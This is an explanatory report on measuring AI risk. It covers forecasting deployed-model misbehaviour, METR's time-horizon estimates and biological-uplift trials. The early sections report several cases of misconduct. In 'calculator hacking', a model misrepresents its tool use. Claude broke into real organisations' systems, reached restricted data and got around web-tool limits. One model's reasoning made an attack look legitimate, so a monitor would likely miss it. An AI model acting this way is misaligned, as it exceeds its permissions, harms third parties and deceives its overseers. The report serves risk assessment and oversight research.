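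The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error seems to have arisen mainly because the simulation ran on a different software set-up from the one real users had. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of that set-up, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. As they acknowledge, this is one fairly common behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about whether the method would find rarer ones.

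Simulating an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, is harder. The result of each step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original run, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original files, records of earlier replies and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

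Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that governments and independent researchers also need ways to test models under realistic conditions. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with the users' consent. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to decide a release on its own.

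Even a simulation of a million real conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of GPT-5.4 misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations. A behaviour just below that level would occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. One could combine the two methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolating from the highest ones. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use for this purpose, though one would still have to extrapolate far beyond the test data.

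Past conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. If a new model can manage a bank account for the first time, no old conversation contains a request to do so, so a larger sample won't help. The test data for GPT-5.4 also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping separate tests for extreme risks, even though models can more easily recognise them as tests.

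### Behaviour found after the fact

Developers discover some misbehaviour only by searching old records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records. The company found them in August, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet.

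Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million records is about one in 120 million. This rate is low partly because Claude had no chance to attack a real system in most of those records. A first automated scan for signs of internet access and similar clues flagged only 9.2 million records. Among the 141,000 hacking tests in the first search, the rate was about one in 47,000. In AISI's challenge, where models had internet access and a hard task, it was one run in 12. These rates apply to different kinds of exposure, and none of them is the rate for ordinary users.

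A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, reached data reserved for people with a paid or authorised account, and got around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. These cases are consistent with the September search, which ruled out only further incidents of similar or greater severity. Taking that result to mean that Claude had done nothing else wrong on real websites would have led to an underestimate of the risk.

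Real incidents avoid the doubt about whether a model was only playing along with a test, but someone has to notice them. Anthropic used an automated monitor to check Claude's records for misbehaviour. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company found that this monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look like a legitimate part of the exercise.

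## METR's time horizon: too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test of ability, the test can no longer measure how much more the model could do. This has happened to the time horizon, one of the most influential measures of AI progress, which the research non-profit METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

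### How METR calculates it

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. They average about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). Each AI model then attempts the task several times, typically six to eight, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

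METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, for example, the model should succeed on 91% of 15-minute tasks, 56% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 70 minutes in this example.

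The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times know as little about the background as a new employee would, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything a professional does in 12 hours. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the quality of the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

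The time horizon is a proxy for how much an AI system could do without supervision. An agent that fails at any task longer than ten minutes can't carry out a research project or a complicated cyberattack alone, but one that can handle a month of work might. METR prioritizes measuring models when the result will help someone assess risks from autonomy. Forecasters also use the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI could automate AI research, which might speed up all further progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that METR's chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

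### The hard tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR therefore had to add much longer ones as models improved.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) presented a larger suite in January 2026. It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them took eight hours or more, up from 14. Only five took 16 hours or more. The additions helped at first. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the interval became wide again:

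| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

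The first four rows are the January estimates, from before METR corrected a mistake that had modestly inflated the horizons of recent models. Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6 but a lower upper limit. That makes little sense as a fact about the models, and it shows how loosely the data constrain the upper limits. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

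In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The upper limit of its horizon therefore depends heavily on the few tasks it failed. A model that solved those too would have no measurable horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50% within the suite.

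Long tasks are scarce partly because timing people on them is expensive. If four professionals attempt a 16-hour task, METR must pay for about 64 hours of skilled work, and some of the professionals may fail. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Cotra also doubts that the concept of a time horizon works for very long tasks. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts, which it can't usefully do with a small bug fix. If AI agents can divide long projects too, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would greatly understate what it can do. Cotra expects that this won't fully work, because dividing a project well requires an understanding of the whole. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty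 by how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

### How much the analysis matters

METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts and recomputing the horizon. The intervals therefore account for chance in which tasks the suite contains and in how the model performed, but not for errors in the human times or for the choice of curve. A March 2026 analysis by METR examined the effect of changing the assumptions about both, focusing mainly on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

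| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same steepness (β) for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The private tasks matter because a developer could, deliberately or by accident, train a model on the public ones, which make up about 15% of the suite. Leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it.

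Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The high scores therefore seem real, and leaving them out probably understates the model's capability. But five tasks can add almost five hours to the estimate, so another equally reasonable selection of tasks could have produced a very different result.

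The choice of curve also affects the estimate, though less obviously. METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores and fitted the curve again. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new scores were strictly better. As METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January, a curve with only two parameters can't fit the short and long tasks separately, so an improvement at one end can lower the estimate at the other.

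Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial. The fitting method penalises each result by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so a failure adds 6.9 to the penalty if the curve gave success a 99.9% chance, but only 3.9 if it gave 98%. Failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, so that it predicts more of them. A flatter curve also falls more slowly among hard tasks, where there is little data to correct it, and so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The table shows the approximate curves that METR's published horizons imply.

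| Task length | Predicted success, actual results | Predicted success, short tasks perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | over 99% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |

The two curves nearly agree between four and eight hours. They differ at 16 hours because of the model's results on tasks that take a few minutes, which are weak evidence about 16-hour tasks. A mistake that METR corrected in March worked the same way. Its software penalized steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

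METR tried several other curves that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the results on that family. The curves predicted best when all models had the same steepness, which puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. This is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, though it is still well inside the original interval.

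The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task recorded as 20 hours might take five. Overestimated tasks are overrepresented among those with the longest recorded times, so the errors don't simply cancel out. A model that solves these overestimated tasks appears to have solved harder tasks than it has.

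Nobody can remove these errors from the data, so METR deliberately made the human times noisier, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this suggests that the standard method's 50% horizon should be 25% to 40% lower. The estimate is very rough, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

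Most of these corrections lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% horizon. So for recent models, METR's standard method probably overstates the length of tasks they can complete half the time and understates the length they can complete 80% of the time. Someone who uses only the 50% figure could overestimate the danger from occasional successes on very long tasks and underestimate how much of the shorter work the model can take over.

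### Independent reanalyses

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They used METR's public data on 26 AI models to estimate the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks, much as an exam board can estimate how hard a question is from who answers it correctly. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

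Difficulty rises steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen task families better than a version of METR's method did on all 12 measures. For some GPT-4-era models, it gave horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

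The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat stretch doesn't explain the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. It matters more as a warning about longer tasks. A straight line fits reasonably well above 30 minutes, but nobody knows whether it still fits past 30 hours, where the suite ends. Another flat stretch there could let a small gain in ability raise a horizon from 40 hours to 200, while a steep stretch would mean that even a large gain raised it only slightly.

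Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. When one model attempted the same task several times, the runs were all passes or all fails in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. As with chatbot prompts written from one template, running a model eight times on the same 16-hour task is a poor substitute for running it on eight different 16-hour tasks.

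The right horizon also depends on how reliable an agent has to be. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a reanalysis of METR's data that required all four attempts at a task to succeed, which made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. The shorter horizon is the relevant one for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. A criminal who can try repeatedly and check the results needs only one success, so for misuse even the ordinary 50% horizon may be too short.

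An evaluator who lacks long tasks might try to predict the results from shorter ones. Under one simple theory, an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed on 25% of 24-hour tasks, compared with 40% on the METR-style curve described earlier. Zhao shows mathematically that evaluators can't infer from a horizon curve how an agent's chance of failure changes during a task, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve.

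Zhao then tested this directly by running four experiments on two openly available models, using artificial tasks that a program could check step by step. When a task had twice as many steps, the models made more mistakes even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the increase seems to have come from the longer lists of data in the prompt, so the result may not carry over to software projects. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that a long task is only as hard as a series of short ones.

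### Whether the trend is safer than the individual readings

Defenders of the chart can answer that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this with a reanalysis of the human times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores people who tried the task and failed. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the successful times alone understate how hard those tasks are. If all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time, which is how long the longest horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

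There are about 7.7 doublings between GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Cutting Opus 4.6's figure by 30% leaves 7.2 doublings over the same period, which lengthens the doubling time by only about 7%. A forecaster can also tolerate errors in the level. At METR's January estimate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023, a 2.3-fold error changes the predicted date of any given horizon by about five months.

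But a decision about a single model depends on that model's time horizon. A developer might, for example, promise stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above ten hours. METR's standard method puts Opus 4.6 above that limit, while each of the alternatives in the table of analyses puts it below. With an error of a factor of 2.3, its horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Even with a reliable doubling time, the developer would not know whether the safeguards are due.

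The trend is less certain than a 10% range implies. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If METR did, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, a larger change than any that ErnestScribbler found.

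*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) makes a broader objection, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve because a new model that solves one more task will appear to continue the line. It also says that METR tends to add only models likely to set a record, and that developers train their models for work similar to METR's tasks. The point about training is strong, since progress on coding tasks may be faster than progress in general. The claim about the curve goes too far, because METR's fit doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. If models had stopped solving longer tasks in 2025, the line would have flattened.

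Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth models to METR's data. All four fit equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed strongly. The measurements that could distinguish between them are those of the newest AI models, which are the least precise.

### Longer tasks and open-ended work

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which it describes as "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks than the old one, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks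 that take a person about a working week. Time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is longer than any task in the January suite, so the old tasks could not have established this result. METR has added longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates of how long people would take, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. If these estimates are as rough as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take between 10 and 160 hours. If the estimates were generally too high or too low, the horizons of all the strongest models would shift together, however many tasks METR added.

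The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for forecasts of automated research, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of a researcher's job. Samples of this work will usually be smaller than samples of coding, because a specialist has to read each proposed evaluation, while a program can check thousands of coding attempts overnight. If staff had scored 30 designs and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

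Programs can check answers in coding and mathematics, which makes those subjects easy to test and lets developers train models on them intensively. An evaluation built mainly from checkable tasks therefore concentrates on the work at which models are improving fastest, and may overstate their ability on other tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

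Records of real use suggest that the overstatement could be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These METR-style horizons were not METR's direct measurements but were extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 80% horizon is also especially sensitive to the statistical method. By Zhao's account, Moss's model changes it by about a factor of ten. That alone would not explain a factor of 33, so much of the gap probably reflects the difference between METR's tidy tasks and ordinary research.

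METR is also trying measures that don't require a supply of ever longer tasks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. In a separate pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave researchers eight hours of working time on the same problem, making a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

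A test like this can distinguish between two models that are both too strong for the old suite, because it measures how quickly people make progress rather than whether a model passes. But everyone in the pilot used AI, so it shows the newer model's advantage over the older one, not how much either adds to a researcher's own work. The pilot also covered only one task, of a kind that suits AI well because a script's running time is easy to measure.

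## Biological misuse: deciding on risk from small human studies

To assess the risk of biological misuse, a developer needs to know how much more likely an attack becomes once people have access to its model. Nobody can observe this increase, whereas METR can watch an AI agent attempt a task.

Large biological attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate their risk by counting them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer, which covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, was 0.3%. That rate implies one such outbreak about every 330 years, or about every 170 years if AI doubled the risk. Nobody could detect that change from the record of outbreaks in time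 to act on it. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Reports of suspicious use don't give a rate either. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These known cases can't show how many others went unnoticed or what would have happened without AI.

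Researchers cannot run experiments on real attacks, because the law bans the development of biological weapons and no ethics board would allow it. They can ask people to write attack plans but must never let anyone carry one out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an unavoidable limit of such research. Specialists can therefore only guess whether a plan would work.

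Evaluators therefore use proxies. They test models on sets of questions and tasks, ask specialists to probe them (expert red-teaming), and run uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with other available tools.

### When question sets stopped reassuring

Question sets are quick to run on every new model, and for some years their results could support a low risk rating. As long as models knew less than specialists, a developer could argue that the models would not help an attacker much. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every AI agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, which combined biology with programming.

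A high score removes the old argument for a low risk rating, but it doesn't establish that the risk is high. Experts write the test questions, and they know what to ask. Only a study with people can show whether novices would ask the wrong question, miss a wrong answer or lack the manual skill to follow a correct one.

### Trials with written plans

The first such studies, in 2024, found little evidence that language models helped participants. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack with or without a language model from summer 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

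Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had more influence on a decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it.

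That ratio compares marks, not the chances of an attack. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. The groups were also so small that one person could shift the result. If one of nine people scores 90% instead of 30%, the group's average rises by almost seven percentage points.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse. The company called this a precaution, because it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests failed to rule this out.

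### The Active Site laboratory trial

Writing a plan requires no laboratory skill. The non-profit Active Site tested laboratory skill between June and August 2025, in the largest trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

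The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

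Most specialists had expected much more. The median forecast in Parry and colleagues' survey was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' median forecasts were higher, at 30% and 40%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

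### How many people a trial needs

The trial was too small to detect moderate uplift because so few people succeeded. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a difference that large. Detecting a change in a rarer event takes many more. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

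where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. As in the calculation for self-driving cars, 0.842 stands for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call the trial's power. The other number is 1.96 instead of 1.645 because this test looks for a difference in either direction. For a doubling from 6% to 12%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 353

The table applies the same formula to other effects, and to a trial of Active Site's size.

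| Success with AI, if 6% succeed without it | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with 77 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | about 1,200 | 11% |
| 12% | 353 | 26% |
| 18% | 111 | 64% |
| 30% | 36 | 98% |

Hong and colleagues used a more lenient test that looked only for an improvement. They calculate that even this test would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success.

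Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. At the same cost per person, a trial with 353 people in each group would cost almost $9 million, though the actual figure would probably be somewhat lower because many of the costs are fixed. METR considers finding people who can run such studies a greater obstacle than money. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year.

A null result from a small trial is still some evidence. Nine people completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, each of them was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled the success rate, about six of them should have come from the AI group, but only four did. That result is about 2.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles success, so someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of a doubling at 29%. The result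 is 33 times as likely with no effect as with a fivefold increase. The trial is therefore strong evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, at least for novices, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

### Signs of smaller effects

Other measures in the trial favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. That count is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the one they had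 registered in advance.

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A developer who relied only on this trial would rate the same kind of assistance as far more dangerous than a developer who relied only on Active Site's trial would.

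Practical skill probably explains much of the difference. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text. Those with AI also lost confidence in its usefulness over the weeks. People with some training may benefit more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and check the answers. An average measured on novices could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

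Even the direction of the overall error is unknown. Bengio and colleagues found that tests of AI in general can overstate or understate its effects in practice, and METR reaches the same conclusion about laboratory trials in biology. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial could overstate what a novice could achieve alone. But participants worked alone for a fixed eight weeks, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might have more time and make better use of the model, so the trial could also understate the risk.

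Selective publication could also bias the evidence. Before Active Site released its results, a board of specialists considered whether publishing them would be dangerous and approved their release. A board might well hold back results from a trial that found large uplift. If that happened regularly, the published trials would make AI look safer than it is.

### Newer trials and newer models

Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model in a much larger trial of written plans. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had 527 participants, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some wrote a plan with AI and some without it, and one group wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved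 AI.

The researchers decided in advance that AI would count as providing "material uplift" if, on at least one measure, it made a statistically significant difference of at least 10% of the scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. By this rule, they found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

A rule fixed in advance stops a company from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results, but this one can easily miss real uplift because both comparisons must detect it. If each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The comparison of revised plans could instead overstate uplift. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time. The biology result is therefore more reassuring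 than RAND's, but it still covers only written plans.

A trial's models are also out of date by the time its results appear. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended. By November 2026, the newest model from Anthropic, one of the companies in the trial, was Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as an advance in the sciences, among other areas. No laboratory trial from 2025 can rule out a large effect from such a model.

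METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether scores on question sets still predict how much AI helps people. Between trials, developers would rely on the question sets, and they would tighten their safeguards if a trial gave worrying results. That works only if a company can still change the model's safeguards after release, which it can't do with an open-weight model because anyone can download and modify it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, without laboratory work, that found no statistically significant difference between one such model and another open model. Like METR's pilot, it compared one model with another, so even a precise result wouldn't show whether both already help attackers.

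### Two verdicts from the same data

Active Site's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means that the trial showed no significant uplift but did not rule out a doubling. The rating therefore depends on what a developer has to prove. The models in the trial needed no safeguards if the developer adds them only after a trial has demonstrated uplift, but they did need safeguards if the developer omits them only after a trial has ruled out a doubling.

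Under either rule, a small trial leaves the starting assumption in place. If a company has to act only on proven uplift, it can test ten people per group and will rarely have to act. Under the opposite rule, the same trial would keep restrictions on a harmless model. If AI made no difference and 6% of novices succeeded with or without it, a trial would need about 510 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of their success rate.

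Those who want proof of uplift can point out that "cannot rule out" applies to almost anything, including search engines and textbooks. If no affordable study can meet a standard, the standard can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. In the best laboratory evidence available, more than nine in ten novices failed with or without AI. Safeguards also hinder legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic explains that a blocked request goes to its less capable model Opus 5, so users still get help, but not from the model they chose.

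The argument for precaution is that leaving out safeguards that turn out to be needed would do far more harm than adding ones that don't. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of doubling a 0.3% annual risk of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people. Releasing it without safeguards then adds 30 expected deaths a year (0.1 × 0.003 × 100,000), and more if the outbreak is larger. Anthropic could loosen unnecessary filters within months, but nobody can undo an outbreak. METR adds that good safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show that it needs them will have them too late.

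The precautionary argument seems stronger for safeguards that a company can adjust. But it depends on the one in ten, and "cannot rule out" doesn't give that number. The phrase covers both a 1% and a 50% chance of serious uplift, which could justify very different restrictions. A developer could make its verdict more informative by reporting the largest uplift its evidence excludes and the uplift at which it would act.

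### How the 2026 system cards word their verdicts

Anthropic's latest system cards don't give a plain yes or no for one kind of biological risk. The company uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones.

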